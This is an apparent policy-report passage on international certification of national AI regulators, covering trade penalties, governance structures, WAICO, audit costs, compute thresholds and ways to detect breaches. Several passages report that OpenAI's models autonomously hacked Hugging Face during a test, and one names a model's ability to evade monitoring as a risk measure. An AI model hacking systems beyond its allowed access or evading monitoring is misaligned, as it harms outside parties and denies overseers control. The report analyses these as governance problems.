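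Certification could stop some developers from moving abroad, though. Suppose the United States required tests that delayed a frontier release by three months. A developer might threaten to train its next model in Lorvia, where the AI office has a history of approving releases with faulty safeguards. If Lorvia would lose its chip supply for allowing this, the threat would be much less believable, and American politicians would have less reason to give in to it.

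This could even help bring in the leading powers. Suppose 15 of the leading power's 100 in costs (C) comes from developers who would leave for laxer countries. If certification closed off those countries and the rival power also accepted audits, C would fall to 25. That is less than the 30 the leading power stands to lose by not complying, so it would comply without a higher penalty.

This would be harder than the invented numbers suggest. Relocation to escape AI regulation is still mostly hypothetical, since frontier developers need a lot of electricity, thousands of chips and staff who may not want to move. The example also depends mostly on the rival's consent, which is much harder to get than Lorvia's.

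The case for including smaller states will grow stronger over time. Dangerous abilities that only a few companies can train today will become cheaper to train, so in a few years Lorvia may have developers who can match the models that worry governments now. A regulator that has already run tests and stopped a release would be much better prepared than one without that experience. Certification would also give a mid-sized country a reason to resist a powerful domestic company, even if it had no effect on the United States or China.

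### Would it be fair?

Lorvia might reasonably ask why it should hire evaluators while the countries with the most dangerous models answer to nobody. FATF has had this problem for years. Maslen reports criticism that FATF's members, most of them rich, write standards for the whole world. A 2019 African Union report noted that South Africa was FATF's only African member. The unfairness also makes the rules less effective. A United Nations office for Africa found that some countries had rushed through laws under the threat of sanctions, then failed to apply them because they lacked money, expertise or political will.

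Giving every state an equal vote might not solve this. Maslen also cites the argument that equal votes could lead to weaker standards, which would help launderers more than poor countries. Lorvia might likewise be better off under strict AI rules it had little part in writing than under weak ones it helped negotiate, because its citizens would also suffer if a dangerous model got loose. But this argument holds only if the strict rules also apply to the countries most likely to release such a model.

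A certifying body could reduce the burden by auditing only states that host frontier developers or very large data centres, and by paying for evaluators in poorer ones. It could also revive the plan that FATF's members rejected, so that a single serious failure, such as a regulator having no power to stop a release, would start a review of any leading AI power. A small country with the same fault but no frontier developer would get advice first.

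The founding agreement could also delay all trade penalties until at least one leading AI power had completed a full audit and published the result. This would spare dependent states from being punished under a standard that the strongest states had never faced. But it would also let the United States and China hold up the penalties for as long as they both refused. Lorvia could still use the audits and training in the meantime, but without penalties, little would deter a developer from seeking out a country with lax regulation.

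## Who would run the certifying body, and which states would join?

The certifying body's legal form and voting rules would affect whether a leading AI power that let auditors in could stop them from publishing a bad result. The founders could set the body up as a United Nations agency like ICAO, a non-treaty intergovernmental body like FATF, or a private or mixed organisation. Trager and colleagues leave the choice open, although their outline of the scheme describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit.

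| Legal form | How fast it can start | Who decides that a country has failed | How a powerful member could block the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency, like ICAO | Usually years | Professional staff | By delaying the audit or withholding money |
| Intergovernmental body without a treaty, like FATF | Months | Member governments, advised by assessors | By finding an ally to veto the listing |
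| Private or mixed body | Months | Its board or staff | By keeping auditors out or ignoring its certificates |

### Speed and vetoes

Treaties are slow to take effect. In December 1944, 52 states signed the convention that created ICAO, but it did not come into force until April 1947. A provisional organisation started work in between. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on international institutions, suggests that formal treaties were easier to agree on then than now. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could keep the country out.

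Jianyun Huang, a Chinese international lawyer, proposes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that states start sooner by first signing a general treaty, then adding duties in separate protocols as they agree on them. The risk is that states would sign the treaty but never agree on the protocol about audits.

Founders would have to wait for a body modelled on ICAO, but a single member would find it hard to block. ICAO's staff make audit findings without a vote by member states, and its Council of 36 states decides most matters by majority. Russia objected to but could not veto the Council's finding in May 2025 that it had broken its obligations when a missile brought down a Malaysia Airlines flight over Ukraine in 2014.

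FATF started much faster, publishing its first Recommendations nine months after the G7 created it. Its weakness is that members need consensus to put a country on a list. An AI body could reverse this rule, so that a failing country would lose its certificate unless the other members agreed to spare it. The WTO has had a similar rule since 1995: members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, reject it. The WTO's appeal system still broke down, because appointing its judges required consensus. An AI body should therefore appoint its chief auditor by majority vote.

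A private or mixed body could also start quickly. Trager and colleagues point to ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, and Gavi, a vaccine partnership whose board includes governments, companies and charities. ICANN does its job well, but critics, including states that want more influence over it, complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. A private certifying body would have a bigger problem with legitimacy, because it would be telling governments that they had failed. Parliaments might be reluctant to close their markets on the word of an organisation they did not control, especially if AI companies helped fund it.

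The certifying body would probably work best if it started without a treaty, like FATF, and had auditors rather than governments make the findings, as ICAO does. Members could negotiate a treaty later, before attaching trade penalties to the results.

### Seats for the most advanced states

Powerful states may refuse to join a body that gives every member an equal vote. Trager and colleagues list three ways to give them more influence: votes weighted by something like GDP, permanent seats on the board, and decisions by consensus, which in practice favour the powerful. They are most interested in the flexible reserved seats used by the IAEA, the nuclear agency. Each outgoing IAEA board gives ten seats to the states it considers most advanced in atomic technology, so a state that falls behind can lose its seat to a newcomer.

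Ten reserved seats would be a lot for AI. Trager and colleagues reproduce figures for 2022 in which the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems, Britain eight, China three, and France, India, Israel, Russia and Singapore one each. A board with ten reserved seats might have included all five countries with only one. Few people would now rank Britain above China, so the founders would also have to define "most advanced". An outgoing board would be tempted to choose a definition that kept its members in place.

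States without frontier developers object on more basic grounds. AI can harm them too, and they could lose access to chips under rules written by the countries that sell the chips. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, count 118 countries that take no part in existing international AI initiatives. Huang argues that an organisation in which all states are legally equal would give poorer countries some leverage. Trager and colleagues accept that states without frontier developers need a voice but don't specify how many seats they should have.

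One solution comes from the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so none can outvote the others by recruiting more members. An AI board of 20 could similarly have five seats for the most advanced states and 15 for the rest, and require a majority of each group to change a standard. The United States and China could not block a change by themselves, because the other three advanced states could outvote them. The 15 other states could not impose a rule that most of the advanced states opposed.

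Findings need more protection than standards. Suppose a finding stood unless 15 of the 19 other board members voted to overturn it. Even with the support of all four other advanced states, a leading power would need 11 votes from the rest of the board. It could buy some of those votes with aid or chips, but buying all 11 would be expensive.

### Who is building what in 2026?

China has moved first. Caixin Global (2026) reports that 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN system. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Iran and Vietnam were among the states that signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding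 members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a report for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

No EU member took part in the July signing, nor did the United States, Japan, South Korea or India. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) notes that the founding document was not yet public, so outsiders knew little about WAICO's structure, budget or membership conditions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, but Hárs notes that he did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

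Nothing in the official accounts suggests that WAICO will audit its members. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) describes three areas of work: helping developing countries build AI skills and access the technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. It also reports an assurance that membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. WAICO therefore looks more like a development agency than a certifying body, which helps explain how China went from proposing it to a signed treaty in about a year.

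WAICO could still grow into a standard-setter. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's view that WAICO will coordinate rules on algorithmic transparency and on classifying the risks of large models. The institute may be describing what it hopes for more than what the agreement says, but shared risk classes would be a first step towards a common standard.

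In May 2026 OpenAI expressed support for a global AI governance organisation led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the organisation would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. This work would provide much of the standard for certifying regulators, but the report mentions neither audits of governments nor penalties. China also seems unlikely to accept American leadership two months before launching its own organisation.

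The UN's forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, includes every country but has little power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, alongside a scientific panel. According to Camelli and de Mooij, it meets for two days a year, does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. A draft of its terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limits it to non-military AI. The Dialogue could not run audits, but it would be a good place for countries outside a certification scheme to criticise a draft standard before it affected their trade.

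The US government has been hostile to global AI governance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Hárs describes the country as vehemently against any regulation of AI, which seems too strong now that the White House has a voluntary testing framework and American officials test models with foreign institutes. The government appears to object mainly to an international authority. A later president might therefore accept a body that left regulation to each state and needed no treaty, though Trump probably would not.

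The most likely founders are some of the countries, mostly European, that called for mandatory testing in September 2026. Together they have a large market but few frontier developers.

### What if there were two certificates?

If a group of Western countries and WAICO, or its successor, each started certifying AI regulators, Japan would probably want only the Western certificate. Iran would want only the Chinese one, since American sanctions would keep it from buying advanced chips whatever its regulator did.

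Many countries in between would want both. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO and now need American licences for advanced chips. Kenya, which Hárs counts among WAICO's founders, also belongs to the international network of AI institutes that includes the United States and Britain. Singapore stayed out of WAICO but does a lot of business with both sides.

A second certificate need not take much extra work if the standards overlap. If both certifiers asked whether the regulator could stop a release, Indonesia could show both the same statute and files. It would have trouble only where the standards conflicted. For instance, a Western certifier might insist that the regulator be independent of the government, while a Chinese one might require it to enforce political controls on content.

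The IAIO proposal's enforcement clause, which requires certified states to cut off uncertified ones, would make it almost impossible for a country to hold certificates from two rival certifiers. If both certifiers adopted the clause and neither certified the other's main sponsor, Indonesia would have to cut off China to keep its Western certificate and the United States to keep its Chinese one. A country that kept both would lose its two most important suppliers, so it would have to choose one certificate. Rival certifiers should therefore leave trade penalties optional, at least until they recognise each other's work.

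Under mutual recognition, certifiers would accept one another's certificates. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to draw up templates for this, along with minimum rules on what developers must document and disclose. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, already uses mutual recognition. Organisations that test products under its schemes review one another, and countries must not require a product to be tested again.

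A country might go to whichever certifier was easier. If the Western auditors refused Lorvia a certificate, it could get one from their rivals and use it to sell in Western markets. To guard against this, the two certifiers could send mixed teams to a few countries every year and compare their conclusions. If they disagreed too often, they would suspend recognition of each other's certificates.

They could also begin with only part of the standard. The Chinese institute thinks China and the United States could still cooperate on models that help people make biological weapons and on civilian technical standards. Each certifier might accept the other's findings about tests for biological dangers and do its own checks on everything else. FATF's regional bodies show that several organisations can share a method, but they formed around a single standard, and merging two standards that already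 had loyal members would be harder.

### A small club or a universal body?

A club is quicker to set up, and its members may trust one another with more technical information. Trager and colleagues add that the threat of a club can help wider negotiations, because a state holding out for better terms knows the others can start without it. But states outside the club have little reason to respect rules they did not help write.

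FATF grew from 16 members into a near-global scheme, but China joined only in 2007, 18 years after FATF began. ICAO was meant to be universal, but the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. Neither starting small nor aiming for universal membership guarantees that a rival power will join early, and an 18-year delay would hardly be workable for an AI scheme.

A club that wants to grow should publish its entry conditions at the start and admit any state that meets them. It should also give some of its first seats to countries without frontier developers. Otherwise, those countries may have already adopted another standard in Shanghai by the time the club is ready to expand.

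### Staff and cost

Audits would be fairly cheap. A body that certified 40 countries and audited each every three years would carry out about 13 audits a year, slightly more than ICAO's recent average of 12 full audits a year.

Suppose each AI audit takes eight people 12 weeks each, including preparation, a two-week visit like FATF's, and drafting. That is 96 weeks of work, or about 2.2 years for one person working 44 weeks a year. The body would therefore need

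13 × 2.2 ≈ 29 auditors.

It might also need 20 people to write and update standards, 25 to build reference models and run tests, and 20 for legal work, translation, security and management. At $250,000 each, including travel and offices, the full staff of 94 would cost $23.5 million a year. Another $20 million for computing and a secure laboratory would bring the total to $43.5 million.

These assumptions are rough, and the one about the laboratory is the least certain. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, so a body that wanted to repeat national tests of frontier models could easily spend several times as much. Borrowing experts from governments, as ICAO and FATF both do, would save some of the auditors' salaries. For comparison, ICAO's entire regular budget, which covers much more than audits, was somewhat over C$100 million a year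 in the early 2020s.

The source of the certifying body's money matters more than the amount. The United States was the largest contributor to the World Health Organization until it left in January 2026, and its departure forced deep cuts. A certifying body that relied on one leading power for a quarter of its budget would hesitate to fail that country's regulator. Its budget of about $44 million a year would be small enough to cap every member's share at 10%, or about $4.4 million.

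## Can certification enforce rules that states apply to themselves?

A certifying body could have secure funding, fair voting rules and good auditors and still rely on each state to enforce the standard at home. How much it could find out would depend on the rule and who was breaking it. For example, a treaty might contain a biology rule and a surveillance rule. The biology rule would prohibit developers from releasing a frontier model until independent evaluators had tested whether it would help someone make biological weapons and the national regulator had accepted the result. The surveillance rule would ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of citizens.

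### From treaty to audit

Both rules pass through the same five stages, and a breach can go unseen at any of them.

| Stage | Biology rule: how a breach could go unseen | Surveillance rule: how a breach could go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | It covers only released models, so developers can use others internally | It exempts national security |
| National law | A preview for selected customers does not count as a release | A minister can authorise surveillance by secret order |
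| Regulator | Its test is too weak to find the ability | It has no authority over the police or intelligence services |
| Firm | The developer submits one version and releases another | The supplier never learns how an agency uses its software |
| Audit | The auditors pick other files | The auditors find no files at all |

Lorvia's AI office might test a model by comparing how well two groups of volunteers plan a laboratory procedure, one using the model and the other using only internet search. If the office recruits only beginners, it could miss how much the model helps a trained biologist.

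Updates are another weak point. Developers improve finished models with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A law that required retesting only after new pretraining could have let the two later versions through untested.

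Still, the biology rule concerns a step that ends in public, with the release of a model. Anyone can see that a Lorvian company has released a model, ask for the date of the test, and open an account to try it.

The surveillance rule has no such event. Suppose Lorvia's interior ministry connects street cameras to face recognition and uses a language model to sort citizens' private messages. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Lorvia may have copied that exclusion in good faith. When the auditors ask the AI office for its surveillance cases, the office truthfully answers that it has none. The word "citizens" leaves another gap, because two friendly governments could each watch the other's people and exchange the results.

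Other states would also care less about a breach of these rules than about a model that helps make a pathogen, which threatens everyone. A government that spies on its own people mostly harms those people, so foreign governments would have to give up trade to protect someone else's citizens. Even if they did, a ruler who depends on surveillance to stay in power might accept almost any trade penalty to keep it.

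### Unable, unwilling or in breach itself

Auditors are best at finding regulators that cannot do their jobs. If nobody at Lorvia's office can explain a biology test report, or the office misses most of the reference models that the certifying body sends it, the weakness is hard to hide. So is a privacy regulator's lack of engineers who can examine a police database. Regulators also have little reason to hide such weaknesses if the finding brings money and training.

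Auditors have a fair chance of finding a regulator that is able but unwilling to enforce its rules. If a minister tells the regulator to approve a model that failed its test, the files will contain the failed result, the approval and perhaps emails from staff who objected. Auditors can also recognise ordinary neglect, since ICAO and FATF regularly find countries with good laws and poor enforcement.

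A more careful office could avoid creating a bad result by ordering an easy test for the national champion, and the file would look like the work of incompetent evaluators. Blind samples would help show whether the office is incompetent or unwilling. If it catches nearly all the dangerous samples but gives the champion a test that a student could see was too easy, it is probably unwilling. Lorvia would fail either way, but training an unwilling office would waste money.

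An audit is least useful when the state itself breaks the rules, because it also controls the files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A secret court had approved the collection since 2006. Three months before the leak, the director of national intelligence had told a Senate hearing that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme. An auditor visiting in 2012 would have found a detailed statute, a specialised court and two congressional committees, and would probably have given the United States a high score for oversight.

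States have also secretly broken rules on biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a huge weapons programme partly hidden behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The convention has no inspectors, and Western governments learned much of what they knew from scientists who defected, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. A state willing to do this is unlikely to submit its weapons laboratory's AI model to its own AI office.

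### One missed model

A certificate describes how a system usually performs, but one failure might be enough for a disaster. Suppose developers in certified countries build five dangerous models a year, and their regulators miss 2% of them, each independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% in a year, and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% in ten years.

Regulators this good would pass almost any audit. A missed model would not necessarily cause harm, since somebody would have to want a weapon, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. But an engineered disease could kill millions before anyone had learned anything from it, whereas a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people and investigators can use it to make the next flight safer. Average performance is therefore a much better guide to safety in aviation than for the biology rule.

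### Military and internal models

The IAIO proposal excludes military and intelligence AI. This exempts most of the surveillance rule's targets, since intelligence services have the strongest reasons to watch whole populations. The exclusion also weakens the biology rule, because a Lorvian developer could sell a tested system to the defence ministry, which could remove the model's safeguards and retrain it on biological data without affecting Lorvia's certificate.

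Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to have some influence on armies, because most military technology rests on civilian products and supply chains, and because people can come to judge military AI by civilian standards. This is plausible for rules on reliability, since no army wants a system that fails at random, but less so for limits on abilities that an army might want. Trager and colleagues also warn that states behind in a military race may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety.

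Models that stay inside a company are a more immediate problem. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A rule about release would not yet apply to any of the three.

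Internal models can already harm outsiders, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face during a test. The IAIO's model licence would cover internal models better than the biology rule does, because the licence applies before training begins. The biology rule could require a test before a model's first internal use as well as before release. But an auditor could not easily check whether the regulator knew of every internal model, since there would be no public list to compare with the regulator's files.

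### Six years is twenty doublings

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured progress by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. On the mostly software tasks they used, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. FATF's evaluation cycle is six years, so if the pace held, a cycle would span

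72 months ÷ 3.6 months = 20 doublings,

which is roughly a millionfold increase. Nobody should treat that as a forecast. The trend could slow, and skill in biology may grow at a different rate from skill in software. But a single year brings more than three doublings, or about a tenfold increase, and a FATF evaluation takes longer than that from start to finish. By the time an equally slow AI audit came out, the models in its files would be obsolete.

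Some findings would stay valid for longer. A regulator with the legal power to stop a release will probably still have it three years later, but its evaluators' methods may be useless by then. Parts of a certificate could therefore expire at different times, perhaps after three years for legal powers and independence and six months for technical skill. The certifier could renew the technical part using blind samples or a short remote exam instead of a full audit.

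### How has the 2023 threshold aged?

The IAIO's example threshold for a model licence, 10²⁴ operations, looked low in 2023 but now looks wiser than the higher ones. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A licence that started at 10²⁶ would have missed them. The IAIO's threshold is a hundredth of that, and probably no leading model is trained with less.

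Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

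The low threshold is still losing its grip on older abilities. If computing needs fall tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues' sources estimated, an ability that takes C operations today will drop below the licence threshold in

2 × log₁₀(C ÷ 10²⁴) years.

For GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, this gives 2.6 years, so a developer could probably match it now without a licence. GPT-4 no longer worries many governments, but the same will happen with models that do. Developing an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need no licence after four years, and developing one that takes 10²⁵ would need none after two. If algorithms are now improving faster than estimated, those periods will be shorter.

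backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another commenter replied that it covers most of the year's Claude models rather than all of them, so the strongest may have used more. That is a fair correction, but it only postpones the problem.

Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and the share of AI development done by AI. These indicate danger more directly than the amount of computation used in training. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a licence that begins before training still needs some figure for computation. A certifying body could use a low computation threshold to decide who must notify the regulator, lower it every year, and base stricter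 duties on test results.

### Five remedies

Continuous monitoring would let the certifying body find skipped tests within days, instead of waiting years for the next audit. Each national regulator could record every biology test in a shared log within a week of running it, with the model's name, the date, the number of attempts and the verdict. The certifying body would compare the log with the models on sale and look for releases without an entry. This would not detect badly run tests or cover models that never went on sale.

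**Urgent information requests** would let the certifying body follow up a suspicion. ICAO's version works because every state has signed an agreement that obliges it to answer. If a newspaper reported that a Lorvian model had explained how to grow a dangerous virus, the office might have ten days to produce its test file. But these requests depend on somebody already suspecting a problem, and a state that is hiding its own programme can lie in its reply. A request in early 2013 about American phone records would probably have brought the same false denial that the Senate received.

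**Retesting by other states** adds evidence from outside the home regulator's control. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads and found one Volkswagen emitting up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Foreign evaluators could likewise buy access to a Lorvian model and test it as ordinary users.

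A second test before release would be better still. If two regulators each miss 2% of dangerous models independently, both will miss the same one 0.04% of the time, and the ten-year risk in the earlier example falls from 64% to about 2%. Real teams share benchmarks and blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. The developer would also have to let a foreign team use an unreleased model. Retesting after release can get an online model withdrawn, but published weights cannot be recalled. It also does not help enforce the surveillance rule.

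Incident reports could reveal problems inside a developer if the law requires the right ones. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

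OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen that law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). A duty to report should therefore depend on what happened, regardless of whether the model was on sale or how much computation went into it.

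Trade penalties could discourage incident reporting. If Lorvia might lose its certificate over one incident, the developer, the AI office and the trade ministry would all have a reason not to report it. The standard should always count a hidden incident against a country, but never a prompt report by itself.

**Protecting whistleblowers** is the only one of the five with much chance of working against a state that breaks the rules itself. The certifying body could take reports directly from officials and engineers, and require every certified state to protect them from dismissal and prosecution. A government would be least willing to keep that promise for the most important disclosures. American prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Leaks also depend on luck. The secret court had been approving the phone programme for seven years before Snowden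 exposed it, and the Soviet weapons programme was well over a decade old when Pasechnik defected.

### Inspectors or mutual trust instead?

One alternative to certification is for international inspectors to inspect developers directly, which would give outsiders more access. Another is for national regulators to accept one another's approvals without any auditor, which would give outsiders less.

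| | Certification of regulators | Direct international inspection | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good for weak regulators, poor for hidden models and for states' own breaches | Good at sites that inspectors can enter, poor elsewhere | Depends on what the partner regulator notices |
| Secrecy | Most technical secrets stay in the home country | Inspectors see some of them | No outsider needs to see them |
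| Speed | The home regulator can act at once, but audits are slow | Inspectors can report within days, but governments may argue over the response | Approvals spread at once, including bad ones |
| Sovereignty | The state opens its regulator's files | The state admits foreign inspectors to its companies | The state accepts foreign decisions at home |

Direct inspection would detect more breaches of the biology rule, because inspectors could test the model instead of reading about the test. They could also see internal models, which certification mostly misses. Trager and colleagues still prefer to leave the inspection of firms to national regulators. National regulators can also respond faster. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the major powers may disagree for months.

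The right to inspect can also go unused or be lost. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. Other governments still learned something from the expulsions, which they would not from a clean record kept by a regulator under the state's control.

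Some developers have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Secrecy limited an earlier exercise, in which the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

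METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted material. International inspectors could work on the same terms. A foreign government would have to trust the inspectors' judgement, but that is easier than trusting a regulator whose own country would suffer from a bad result.

Mutual recognition requires the most trust. It works best above a shared minimum, as in Chinese aviation law, which recognises foreign pilots' licences if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Under EU rules, one member state's approval of a car model was valid in all the others, so a single weak check could let a polluting car into the whole market. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed this danger, the EU gave the European Commission powers to test cars already on sale, order recalls and review the national authorities. Mutual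 recognition survived only with added retesting, which made it more like certification.

For the biology rule, combining methods would work better than relying on any one. Certification could cover every state with a frontier developer, and teams from other certified regulators could inspect the few developers with the most advanced unreleased models. Under the treaty, refusing to admit these inspectors could count as a failed audit, so a country could not keep its certificate by hiding its most dangerous models.

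The certificate should not cover the surveillance rule unless states first drop the exemption for intelligence services, which few would do. Otherwise auditors would be certifying conduct they had no right to examine, and a government that watched everyone could use the certificate to answer its critics.
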